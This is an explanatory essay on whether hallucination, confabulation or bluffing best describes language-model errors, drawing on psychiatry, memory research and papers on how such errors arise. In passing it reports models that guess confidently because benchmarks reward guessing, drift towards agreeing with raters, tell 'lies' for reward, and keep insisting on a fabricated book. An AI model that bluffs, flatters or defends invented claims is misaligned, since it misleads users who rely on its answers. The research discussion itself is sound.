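# Confabulation, Memory and Other Human Metaphors for Language-Model Errors

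## How language models produce false statements, and how metaphors explain them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Some of that text is false. A model may credit a book to the wrong author, or give a date of birth for someone whose birthday appears nowhere in its training data. These errors are usually written in the same fluent, assured style as its correct answers. The common name for such an error is hallucination, a word from psychiatry. Some researchers prefer confabulation, which comes from the clinical study of memory disorders. Others describe models as forgetting, bluffing or bullshitting. Each of these words is a mental metaphor, meaning that it describes a machine's behaviour in terms taken from the human mind.

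The word people use for a model's error can affect how they respond to it. Someone who thinks the model has forgotten a fact will look for a way to help it remember, while someone who thinks it is bluffing will ask what rewarded the bluffing. To judge whether either response addresses the cause of the error, one needs to know roughly how the model works.

### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by giving each possible next word a probability. After the phrase "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase. (Strictly,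 the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The software answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a probable next word is "Charles", and after that, "Darwin".

Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the four words above were the whole list, a temperature of 1 would leave their probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 44 to 58 percent and cut "that" from 8 to 2 percent, while a temperature of 2 would flatten the list, giving "all" 35 percent and "that" 15 percent. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the software always picks the most likely word.

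Because of sampling, the same question can get a different answer on each run. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network, which are set during training. The largest models have trillions of them. In the first and longest phase of training, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and after each miss the training software adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The model picks up facts as a by-product. It will do better at completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own'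 is" if its weights somehow hold the name Virginia Woolf. But the procedure compares each prediction only with the token that actually came next, without separately checking whether it is true, and the model can't decline to predict. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, identifies this requirement to always guess as the root of the problem.

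Pretraining produces a base model, whose guesses can look odd to someone expecting answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) took Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and ran it without its usual chat format on the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". It continued with "pickleball". The model had no information about any Michael Batkin, but such sentences nearly always go on to name a sport, so the completion was a sound prediction of text.

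Developers then train the base model further, in a phase called post-training. They train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. They also use pairs of responses to the same request, one of which a human or another model preferred, and adjust the weights to make responses like the preferred one more likely. A last stage rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Developers also use post-training to train the model to decline to answer some questions. When asked in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, the same Claude 3.5 Haiku responded with an apology and the statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

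A trained model draws on two sources when it answers a question. One is its weights, which store information from training and stay fixed during a conversation. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* uses the term "parametric memory". The other source is the context window, the text the model can use while producing its answer. This text consists of the question, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the software has added. Anthropic's current flagship models take up to a million tokens of context, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The company's *Glossary* compares the context window to a "working memory", so both sources have names from psychology.

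### One wrong answer and five possible causes

Lindsey and colleagues recorded an error that is a good test case for all of these metaphors. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy." Karpathy is a prominent researcher in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. The answer began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is" and gave the title "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and among the most famous in the field, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it, not Karpathy.

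Lindsey and colleagues call the answer a "reasonable guess", since a deep learning researcher might well have written a well-known deep learning paper. They were puzzled that the model guessed at all. When they made the same request about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors, the model's output was an apology and a statement that it could not confidently name a paper of his.

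Several different faults could have led to the Karpathy answer, and its wording does not reveal which of them did.

Perhaps the weights hold no link between Karpathy and any paper he wrote. Kalai and colleagues show why a base model would then tend to produce a falsehood. They compare writing text with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The two tasks are then related by an inequality:

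err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv is the share of statements it missorts in an even mixture of valid ones and errors ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small after pretraining. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so when one is absent from the training data, the model sorts statements about it little better than chance, and err_iiv is near one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. The error rate on such birthdays is therefore close to one. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text very poorly, and pretraining optimises imitation. A companion result about rare facts implies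 that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

That argument fits obscure facts better than it fits Karpathy's papers, which many web pages presumably list. It also doesn't explain the contrast with Batson. The model probably had even less information in that case, yet it declined to answer.

So the model may have stored the right title in its weights but failed to retrieve it in response to that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses empty shelves as an image for facts a model never stored, and lost keys for facts it stored but fails to retrieve. Its example is the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly name the club when asked where Oasis first played, but still fail when asked which band first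 played there. A partly successful retrieval is plausible in Karpathy's case, because he co-authored a different paper with "ImageNet" in its title, a 2015 overview of an image-recognition contest.

Another possible explanation is that a check failed. The reply about Batson suggests that some process in the model separates questions it can answer from those it can't, and that this process wrongly classed the Karpathy question as answerable. Psychologists call this kind of check monitoring. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model and found a mechanism that responds to familiar names, which supports this explanation.

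Training may also have rewarded guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks developers use to compare models award points this way, and they argue that optimising for such tests produces models that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives as another explanation the finding that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, which post-training then reinforces. That seems less relevant to the Karpathy example, since the request contained no opinion to agree with.

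A model may also make a false statement because its training text was wrong. For example, some web page may credit Karpathy with the ImageNet paper. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free data in their proof to show that clean data would not be enough to prevent errors, and they expect the errors and half-truths in real data to raise the error rate.

These causes can combine. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces such errors to pretraining, post-training and inference, when people use the finished model. All three stages can contribute to one wrong answer. For example, pretraining may never have fixed a title in the weights, post-training may have left a check unreliable, and sampling may have produced an unlucky draw.

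### Metaphors as mappings

People who say that Claude "confabulated" a paper, or "forgot" who wrote it, are picking a cause from this list, often without noticing. A theory from linguistics describes what they are doing. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphor is as much a part of thought and action as of language. They defined its essence as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". English speakers talk of attacking claims, defending positions and winning arguments, and they behave accordingly, treating the other person as an opponent and planning a strategy. Lakoff and Johnson suggested that people in a culture that thought of argument as a dance would argue so differently that an outsider might not recognise it as arguing.

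*The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1992) describes a metaphor as a mapping, or set of correspondences, between two domains. The source domain is the familiar field that the metaphor borrows from, and the target domain is the field it helps people to understand. When people talk of love as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, their common goals to destinations and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. The mapping lets anyone who knows about travel draw conclusions about love without further instruction. Travellers in a stuck vehicle can try to get it moving, sit in it and give up on arriving, or get out and leave it, and a couple who say "we're stuck" have corresponding options.

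In Calderon and colleagues' metaphor of shelves and keys, a full shelf can be read as a fact in the weights, and a key as whatever brings the fact out. The remedy for an empty shelf is to fill it, which for a model means more training data or a larger network. If the key is lost, filling shelves won't help, and the effort should go into post-training or into letting the model generate intermediate reasoning before it answers. Calderon and colleagues say they take their technical terms, encoding and recall, from human memory.

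A mapping also leaves things out. Lakoff and Johnson observe that the battle metaphor draws attention away from the cooperative side of an argument, in which the other person is giving up time to try to reach mutual understanding. The shelf metaphor likewise suggests that each fact has its own place. It takes experiments to find out whether anything in a model's weights corresponds to this, but the metaphor makes it easy to assume that something does.

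### Naming, explaining, experimenting

How much such gaps matter depends on what the metaphor is for. Often it is only meant to name an error. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucinate" in their title and note on the first page that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". The two are compatible, because a name is useful if people apply it to the same cases, whatever its origin. Researchers don't apply "hallucination" to the same cases, however. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found them using it for factual mistakes, departures from a source document, faulty reasoning and answers that openly express doubt.

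A metaphor that is meant to explain an error has to meet a higher standard, because its correspondences have to hold. Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student who bluffs in an exam. Benchmarks correspond to exams, and the scoring rule to the marking scheme. The comparison suggests a remedy, which is to stop penalising "I don't know", and it also makes the explanation testable. If developers changed the scoring and models kept guessing just as often, that would count against the explanation, even if "bluff" still seemed an apt word.

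A metaphor can also suggest a useful experiment, even when it is inaccurate. Psychologists have long known that people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", failing to apply their knowledge that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues adapted this idea into a test for language models, asking the same question in several different wordings to see whether any of them gets the right answer. The result is informative about the model even if it works nothing like the mind of a person who misses the switch from Noah to Moses.

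Researchers can test a model from the outside by rewording a question. Interpretability research studies the activity inside the network, and its tools provide much of the evidence about these metaphors. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with a concept or function, such as Texas or a familiar name. They label it by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label is an interpretation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the internal activity, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

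To find out what the model does use, researchers change its internal activity and watch what happens to the output. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the answer became Sacramento. Anthropic likens the technique to the way neuroscientists alter activity in one part of a brain to learn what that part does, so here the borrowed idea supplies a method. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also traced the steps through a simplified stand-in for the model, so they treat each tracing as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model itself.

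## Hallucination or confabulation: what the clinical words mean and how well they fit

Computer scientists were using the word hallucination long before modern chatbots existed, at first for something they wanted a program to do. Eric Mjolsness used it in his 1986 doctoral thesis. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published an algorithm for "face hallucination", which turns a small, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. The blurred picture doesn't contain the exact line of an eyelid, so the algorithm adds a likely one, based on other faces. As late as 2021, Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues used the word in the title of a *Nature* paper on designing new proteins, where the aim is to invent something that doesn't yet exist.

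### From unfaithful translations to false answers

Translation researchers gave "hallucination" a negative meaning. In the 2000s they used it for a fault in statistical translation systems, and in 2017 researchers at Google used it for neural translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries used it similarly, for anything in a summary that the original document didn't support.

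In this older technical sense, a hallucination is output unfaithful to its source, whether or not it is true. Suppose a news story gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening. A summary that repeats the error is still faithful to the story. If the model instead supplies the correct year from its weights, the summary counts as a hallucination because that year appears nowhere in the story. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Meng Cao, Yue Dong and Jackie Cheung, which found that some of these "factual" hallucinations could improve summaries.

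A chatbot often has no source document. When someone asks it who wrote a paper, its answer can only be checked against the facts, so "unsupported by the source" easily became "false". In a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy had already written that a language model of his hallucinated a link in a citation. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations and defined them as "confident statements that are not true". Newspapers took up the word after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023. *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, repeats a claim that the chatbot sense came from a *New York Times* article of February 2023, but Karpathy's and Meta's uses are earlier.

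### What hallucination means in psychiatry

*Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) starts from the psychiatric definition of a hallucination as a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Someone who hears a voice in an empty room, for example, is hallucinating. Clinicians see hallucinations in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and Parkinson's disease, among other conditions.

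Smith and colleagues object to "hallucination" because a language model has no sensory experiences and so can't mistake one for reality. They also worry that the word implies consciousness, for which they see no evidence. Undark's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's bullshitting* (2023) makes the same objection and adds that a model has no beliefs in the conventional sense. The objection seems right if the word is meant to explain the errors. It matters less if the word only names them, since people who read that a chatbot hallucinated a court case don't think it saw one.

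The older technical use of "hallucination" was closer to the clinical one than today's is. In translation or summarisation, a hallucination is output that reports something the source text didn't contain. The source text can be treated as the stimulus, so this use keeps the clinical idea of a missing stimulus, although no experience is involved. When a chatbot answers a factual question from its weights, there is no source text to play that role, so neither part of the clinical definition applies.

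Psychiatrists have also complained of stigma. Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a humanities computing centre in Denmark, argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 that "hallucination" is imprecise and potentially stigmatising. They would rather use specific labels from the study of reasoning, such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization", according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. "Hasty generalization" suits the Karpathy answer quite well, but not an invented birthday, because there is nothing the model is generalising from.

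Robin Emsley, writing in the journal *Schizophrenia* in 2023, called ChatGPT's errors "fabrications and falsifications". Those are the usual terms for scientific fraud, so they avoid the association with illness but suggest intent. Joseph Thornton preferred "confabulation". In a letter that AuntMinnie reported, he wrote that it matches clinical usage and avoids further stigma for people who experience hallucinations. But confabulation is also a symptom, mostly of dementia and brain injury, and it's hard to see why those patients would mind less. If stigma were the main concern, the terms from logic would be better.

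### What confabulation means in the clinic

A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of brain damage that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1, may be unable to remember yesterday. She may instead describe a visit from her sister that never happened, believing that she remembers it. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) defines confabulations as false memories that fill gaps in memory, produced without intention to deceive, and calls them "honest lying". Confabulation also occurs in Alzheimer's disease, after head injuries and after the rupture of an artery at the front of the brain. The accounts are usually coherent, and patients often build them from things that happened to them at some other time.

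Clinicians distinguish provoked from spontaneous confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a response to a question or a memory test, and it is common in amnesia and dementia. Korsakoff patients confabulate in this way mainly when they are asked about their own past or when the right answer would be "I don't know". Spontaneous confabulations come without any cue and are rarer. Some patients act on them, for example by trying to leave the hospital for a job they gave up years ago.

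*"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a 2023 post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, applies this distinction to chatbots. A false answer to a direct question would be provoked, and a false detail added while the model elaborates on something else would be spontaneous. The parallel is useful for sorting errors, but the spontaneous category fits chatbots only loosely. Everything a chatbot writes responds to a prompt, and a wrong date in a long biography has little in common with a patient putting on his coat to go to work.

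Scholars also disagree about whether confabulation has to involve memory. In *Brain Fiction* (2005), the philosopher William Hirstein separated three concepts of confabulation. On the mnemonic concept, a confabulation is a false report of a memory. On the linguistic concept, it is a false or fictional story, whether or not the speaker offers it as a memory. On the epistemic concept, people confabulate when they confidently claim and believe something on poor grounds and don't realise that the grounds are poor, though they ought to.

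The epistemic concept covers patients who deny that a paralysed arm is paralysed, although their memory may be fine. It also covers split-brain patients, who invent reasons for what one half of their body is doing after surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), an early argument for the word "confabulate", describes these patients alongside amnesic ones. False accounts that models give of their own behaviour raise separate questions. The epistemic concept depends on the grounds for a claim, so the claim does not have to be false. A model that guesses a birthday correctly would have confabulated just as much as one that guesses wrong.

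How well "confabulation" fits language models depends largely on which concept of it a writer has in mind. The linguistic concept applies easily but is uninformative, since it would be hard to use it to distinguish an error from a short story written on request. The epistemic concept identifies a real fault, answering without adequate grounds. But it also requires belief and some standard for what the speaker should have realised, and both are difficult to establish for a model.

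### The argument from patients, and the two hemispheres

Smith and colleagues make the best-known case for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". They argue that hallucination is perceptual and that models don't perceive. They describe confabulation as reconstruction, in which a patient, influenced by existing knowledge, expectations and context, puts together wrong details without recognising them as wrong. Language models, they say, generate answers from patterns learned in very large datasets, and those answers depend heavily on context. They conclude that "confabulation" describes this process better and doesn't imply consciousness.

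The last step is weak. In the clinic, confabulation differs from lying because the patient, a conscious person, sincerely believes what she is saying. Smith and colleagues can use the word without implying consciousness only by dropping that sincere belief from its meaning, and a defender of "hallucination" could equally drop the experience and keep the rest. The better argument for "confabulation" is that answering from stored information is more like remembering than perceiving.

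They also suggest that the randomness of a model's output probably accounts for its false details, but it can explain only a small part of them. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, yet the errors remain, because if the weights don't encode a person's birthday, the most probable date is still a guess.

Clinicians often see confabulation after damage to the right side of the brain. Smith and colleagues draw on the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist's account of the hemispheres, in which the left hemisphere working without the right produces thinking that is literal, focused on detail and sequence, and unrealistically self-satisfied. They compare a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, and a person who checks its output in a hospital to the right hemisphere, which supplies context and judgement. They also expected that several specialised models would very soon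 interact in a structured way, like connected brain regions, but that artificial counterparts of empathy might be years away.

The comparison with brain hemispheres adds little to the argument for checking a model's output. Hospitals have good reason to do that anyway, and the anatomy doesn't help them decide which outputs to check or how. The comparison is also less precise than what neurologists know. The form of confabulation in which patients act on false memories is most strongly linked to a small region behind the forehead, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. Researchers attribute it to the failure of a specific process that tests whether a thought refers to the present. The hypothesis that a similar check fails in a model would be more precise than the hypothesis that the model lacks a hemisphere.

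### Hinton's argument from ordinary memory

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also uses the word "confabulation", but he bases the comparison on how healthy people remember. In the 2025 Nobel Prize Conversations interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he described remembering as "just making up a story that sounds plausible to us". On his account, the brain doesn't store an event as a file. The event changes the strengths of connections between neurons, and remembering builds a story from those connections, which later learning has also changed. A language model similarly generates each answer afresh, using weights instead of connections between neurons. In both cases, he argues, there is no sharp line between recalling something and making it up.

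One of Hinton's examples is John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified under oath about Watergate without knowing that Nixon had taped their conversations. According to *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future*, a summary of one of Hinton's talks, Dean described meetings that never took place, with details that were plausible given what he knew.

The premise about people has good support. Ciara Greene, a psychologist who studies memory, told Middlebrooks (2025) that people reconstruct their memories and that taking in misinformation is a side effect of this process. She thinks many supposed memory problems come from expecting the wrong things of memory. The premise about models needs a qualification. Hinton has said that networks store only weights, not text, but a model can still reproduce some of its training text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence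 Risk Management Framework* (2024) notes that attackers have got models to reveal sensitive passages from their training data. This doesn't refute Hinton, since people can recite poems too, but it shows that both people and models range from near-exact reproduction to pure guesswork. The interesting question is where a given answer falls on that range.

Dean's testimony is a weaker comparison for language-model errors than it looks. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared it with the tapes in 1981 and found that Dean had often got the conversations badly wrong but was right about the larger facts, that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew. Dean had been in the room, so his errors distorted a real experience, and a sensible listener could have learned a lot from them. DeepSeek-V3 may have had no information about Adam Kalai's birthday to distort when it gave three different dates for it.

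Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of neural networks, presses this difference in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. People make mistakes, he replies, but outside disorders such as schizophrenia their mistakes are very different from a model's. His example is the false claim that he owns a pet chicken called Henrietta. He has never met a person who would make up something like that, except as a joke. (Hinton had offered Marcus himself as an example of a person confabulating, on the grounds that he makes up how neural networks work.)

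Marcus probably underrates what healthy people will invent under pressure. Psychologists study this with a method called forced confabulation, in which an interviewer insists on an answer to a question about something that never happened. Some participants, children more often than adults, later remember their inventions as real events. A base model is similarly constrained, since it always has to output a prediction. What is demanded of people also affects how they answer. Children who know that accuracy counts say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions about as often as adults do.

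This gives Hinton's comparison some content but limits what it can explain. If all remembering is making up a plausible story, then Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answer about the capital of Texas is as much a made-up story as its wrong answer about Karpathy. Hinton's argument explains why we should expect errors from a system that reconstructs. It can't explain why one answer fails and another succeeds, which someone trying to fix the model needs to know.

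### How closely the features match

#### A gap

Patients confabulate where memory fails, and many false answers from models concern things the weights don't contain. But the gaps differ in kind. A patient has usually lost the memory of an event in her own life, and de Boer and colleagues point out that a model has no such memories. Its gaps come from limits in the training data or in how the weights store facts, so they are mostly in general knowledge, where Korsakoff patients are less prone to confabulate.

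Some errors involve no gap. De Boer and colleagues list trick questions among the conditions in which ChatGPT confabulates, and give the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. A model that answers "two" may well have the story of Noah in its weights. De Boer and colleagues exclude a model that repeats an error from its training data. They call it misinformed, as one would call a person who had read a bad encyclopedia. This distinction is one reason the word "confabulation" is useful, because "hallucination" in its present sense covers both kinds of error.

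#### No intent to deceive

The absence of intent to deceive looks like the easiest condition to meet, so meeting it is weak evidence. In a patient, it is informative because she is capable of lying. If a model has no intentions, it meets the condition just as a broken thermometer does. If some models do something that deserves to be called deception, the condition becomes more informative, but then it needs testing case by case.

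#### Belief

The patient who describes her sister's visit is convinced that it happened. De Boer and colleagues compare this with a language model, which has no built-in fact-checking and no awareness of whether its output is true. The model therefore lacks doubt about its output, but this does not amount to believing it, as the patient believes her story.

One behavioural substitute is to check whether the model's later output relies on the false statement. It often will, because the statement stays in the context window and affects the prediction of everything after it. According to Sui and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Kevin Liu and colleagues treats confabulation as a mismatch between the confidence of a model's answer and the confidence that a probe of the model's internal activity gives to that answer being true. A confabulating patient is supposed to have no such mismatch, because she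 says what she thinks. So at least one technical paper uses a term that requires sincerity in the clinic for something closer to insincerity.

#### Coherence

Confabulation matches model errors well in two respects. Both confabulations and models' false answers make sense in context, whether that is a patient's life or a conversation. Both also depend on how a question is worded. In a well-known eyewitness study, people asked about cars that "smashed" into each other were more likely to remember broken glass. De Boer and colleagues compare this to asking a model to explain why vaccines cause autism, a request that contains a false premise.

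#### Resistance to correction

Many patients stay confident despite contrary evidence and are unconcerned when someone points out an error. Early versions of ChatGPT sometimes behaved like this. One credited the scholar Harold Coward with a book he never wrote, *Dynamic Canonicity*, and kept repeating that the book was real when the user pressed it. But training on human preferences also pushes models towards agreement. A model that drops a false claim at the first objection, and perhaps drops a true one just as fast, doesn't resemble these patients. Persistence in an error seems to vary with the model and the prompt, whereas in patients it is part of the condition.

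Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, may offer a way to use that variation. He argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception and that "confabulation" fits better. He then distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation by function, for use in clinical settings. In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief that a person holds on to despite the evidence. If the adjective keeps that meaning, the distinction would separate errors that a model drops when a doctor questions them from errors that it maintains. Knowing which kind a model makes would be useful in a hospital, and one could test for it without settling whether the model believes anything.

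De Boer and colleagues conclude that the similarity is in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps and seeking coherence, and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, go further and reject both words, even as metaphors. Given the features of confabulation, the word seems to fit errors in which a model lacks the relevant information and produces a plausible answer, but to fit badly as a general word for false output.

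### Speech recognition, where "hallucination" fits better

Whisper, an OpenAI system that turns recorded speech into text, sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. De Boer and colleagues, who prefer "confabulation" for chatbots, think "hallucination" fits better here because Whisper receives an outside signal and its output contains something that wasn't in that signal. They note that the likeness is in function, since Whisper doesn't hear anything.

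Their most convincing parallel concerns weak signals. Whisper invents more text when there is no speech or when a speaker articulates poorly. People who hear voices are likewise more prone to perceive words in ambiguous sounds, and hearing loss raises the risk of auditory hallucinations. The odds rise by a factor of 1.02 for each decibel of loss in the better ear, so a loss of 35 decibels doubles them.

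De Boer and colleagues explain the resemblance with theories of the brain as a predictor, which treat perception as a combination of expectation and evidence. In the notation of probability, a listener of this kind would judge a sequence of words by

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is how probable the words are, given the sound. On the right, the first term measures how well the words would account for the sound, and the second how likely they were to begin with. With clear speech, the first term is high for the words actually spoken and very low for others, so expectation hardly matters. With silence or noise, the first term is nearly the same for any sequence of words, so the most probable words are those that were most expected to begin with. De Boer and colleagues note that Whisper doesn't carry out this calculation, but training has given it strong expectations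 about text, and its output depends mostly on those when the audio contains little information.

Other parallels in their comparison are more superficial. In a study of Whisper that they cite, 38 percent of the invented passages contained explicit harm, such as violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes, and violence or death alone made up 19 percent. The voices that patients hear are often abusive or threatening too. Whisper may repeat a phrase endlessly, and the voices also tend to be repetitive. Whisper occasionally writes in another language when the user has specified English, and bilingual patients may hear voices in either of their languages. But Whisper's violent sentences reflect its training data, while theories of voice-hearing appeal to inner speech, which Whisper lacks. A signal in the brain normally marks inner speech as the person's own, and when this fails, people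 can take their inner speech for someone else's voice. Two systems can produce similar content for unrelated reasons, so the content is poor evidence of a common mechanism.

The same caution applies to De Boer and colleagues' comparison of temperature with dopamine. Raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied and error-prone, and some theories hold that dopamine adjusts how much weight the brain gives evidence relative to expectation. De Boer and colleagues acknowledge that temperature is one number, while dopamine acts through several types of receptor and has different effects in different brain regions.

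### Are false outputs better stories?

Sui and colleagues have a different reason for defending the word "confabulation". They think the errors have some value. People often fill gaps in their information with a consistent story, and telling stories helps them make sense of things and communicate. Sui and colleagues define confabulation in models as a similar "narrative impulse", and predict that false outputs will read more like stories than true outputs do.

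To test this, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had marked as containing a story or not. For any text, it gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is a story, and they use this number as a measure of "narrativity". They applied it to three existing collections of conversational responses that other researchers had labelled for hallucination. Here are the average scores:

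| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated responses | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

The hallucinated responses score highest on narrativity in all three collections. In a regression on 43,842 responses, moving from a narrativity of 0 to 1 raises the predicted chance of a full or partial hallucination label from about 59 to 73 percent. Sui and colleagues also measured coherence, using a second classifier trained to detect incoherent dialogue. They found that more story-like responses were more coherent. The effect is statistically significant but tiny. Predicted coherence rises from roughly 0.61 to 0.69 across the whole range of narrativity, and narrativity accounts for well under 1 percent of the variation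 in coherence.

The sources in the table's second column limit what these results show about chatbots. The FaithDial responses came from people chatting about Wikipedia topics, so anything they show about stories applies to humans. HaluEval is the only collection in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated responses, and its gap is by far the smallest, at 0.017. Even those responses are not ordinary errors, because HaluEval's creators instructed ChatGPT to write plausible false answers. FaithDial's comparison group is also a problem, because Sui and colleagues count every response without a hallucination label as truthful. These include generic and uncooperative replies, and a reply that avoids the question will rarely read like a story.

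The study gives only slight support to the idea that models drift into storytelling when they lack facts. Sui and colleagues don't claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they say that only experiments with human readers could show whether people benefit from story-like errors. Their broader point, which doesn't depend on the data, is that people want a model to produce plausible continuations when they ask for fiction, so a developer who completely suppressed that ability would lose the fiction too.

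### The word in official use

"Confabulation" received its most official endorsement in July 2024, when NIST listed it among twelve risks of generative AI, alongside data privacy and information security. NIST's risk profile defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing. A footnote cites, as a reason for avoiding those two terms, some commenters' objection that they attribute human characteristics to machines. It doesn't explain why the same objection wouldn't apply to "confabulation", which is a word for a symptom of dementia.

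NIST also uses "confabulation" more broadly than any clinician would, in effect as a new label for the existing category of hallucination. The term covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, which is the old sense of "hallucination" in translation and summarisation. It also covers statements that contradict something the model wrote earlier, invented citations, and faulty reasoning offered in support of an answer. The model need not have a gap in its information. A model that confidently repeats an error from its training data would qualify, although de Boer and colleagues would call it misinformed.

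Other writers still define confabulation as filling a gap. Sui and colleagues quote a 2023 definition by Mohamed Nejjar and colleagues, in which a model confabulates when it "seemingly fills gaps" in its information with plausible-sounding words. Some technical papers define the term numerically, by how much a model's answers vary when someone repeats the question. Readers of AI papers therefore can't assume that "confabulation" has its clinical meaning, or even that it refers to the same errors from one paper to the next.

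## Turning confabulation into a measurement

To catch confabulations automatically, an engineer needs a definition that software can apply to a model's output. The definition can't depend on belief, sincerity or damaged memory, because software can't observe them. Researchers have proposed several workable but conflicting definitions since 2024. The two most relevant here come from papers co-written by the computer scientist Yarin Gal. In the 2024 paper, a confabulation is a wrong answer that may change when one asks the same question again, whereas in the 2026 paper it is an answer that stays wrong however one asks.

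### Wrong and arbitrary

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses "confabulation" for fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary here means that the answer depends on irrelevant details, such as the random seed used to sample it. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, on one run and "KRAS G12D", a different mutation of the same protein, on the next.

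They leave out errors they think have other causes, such as consistent mistakes learned from a common misconception in the training data, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. De Boer and colleagues made a similar distinction when they described a model that repeats a training error as misinformed.

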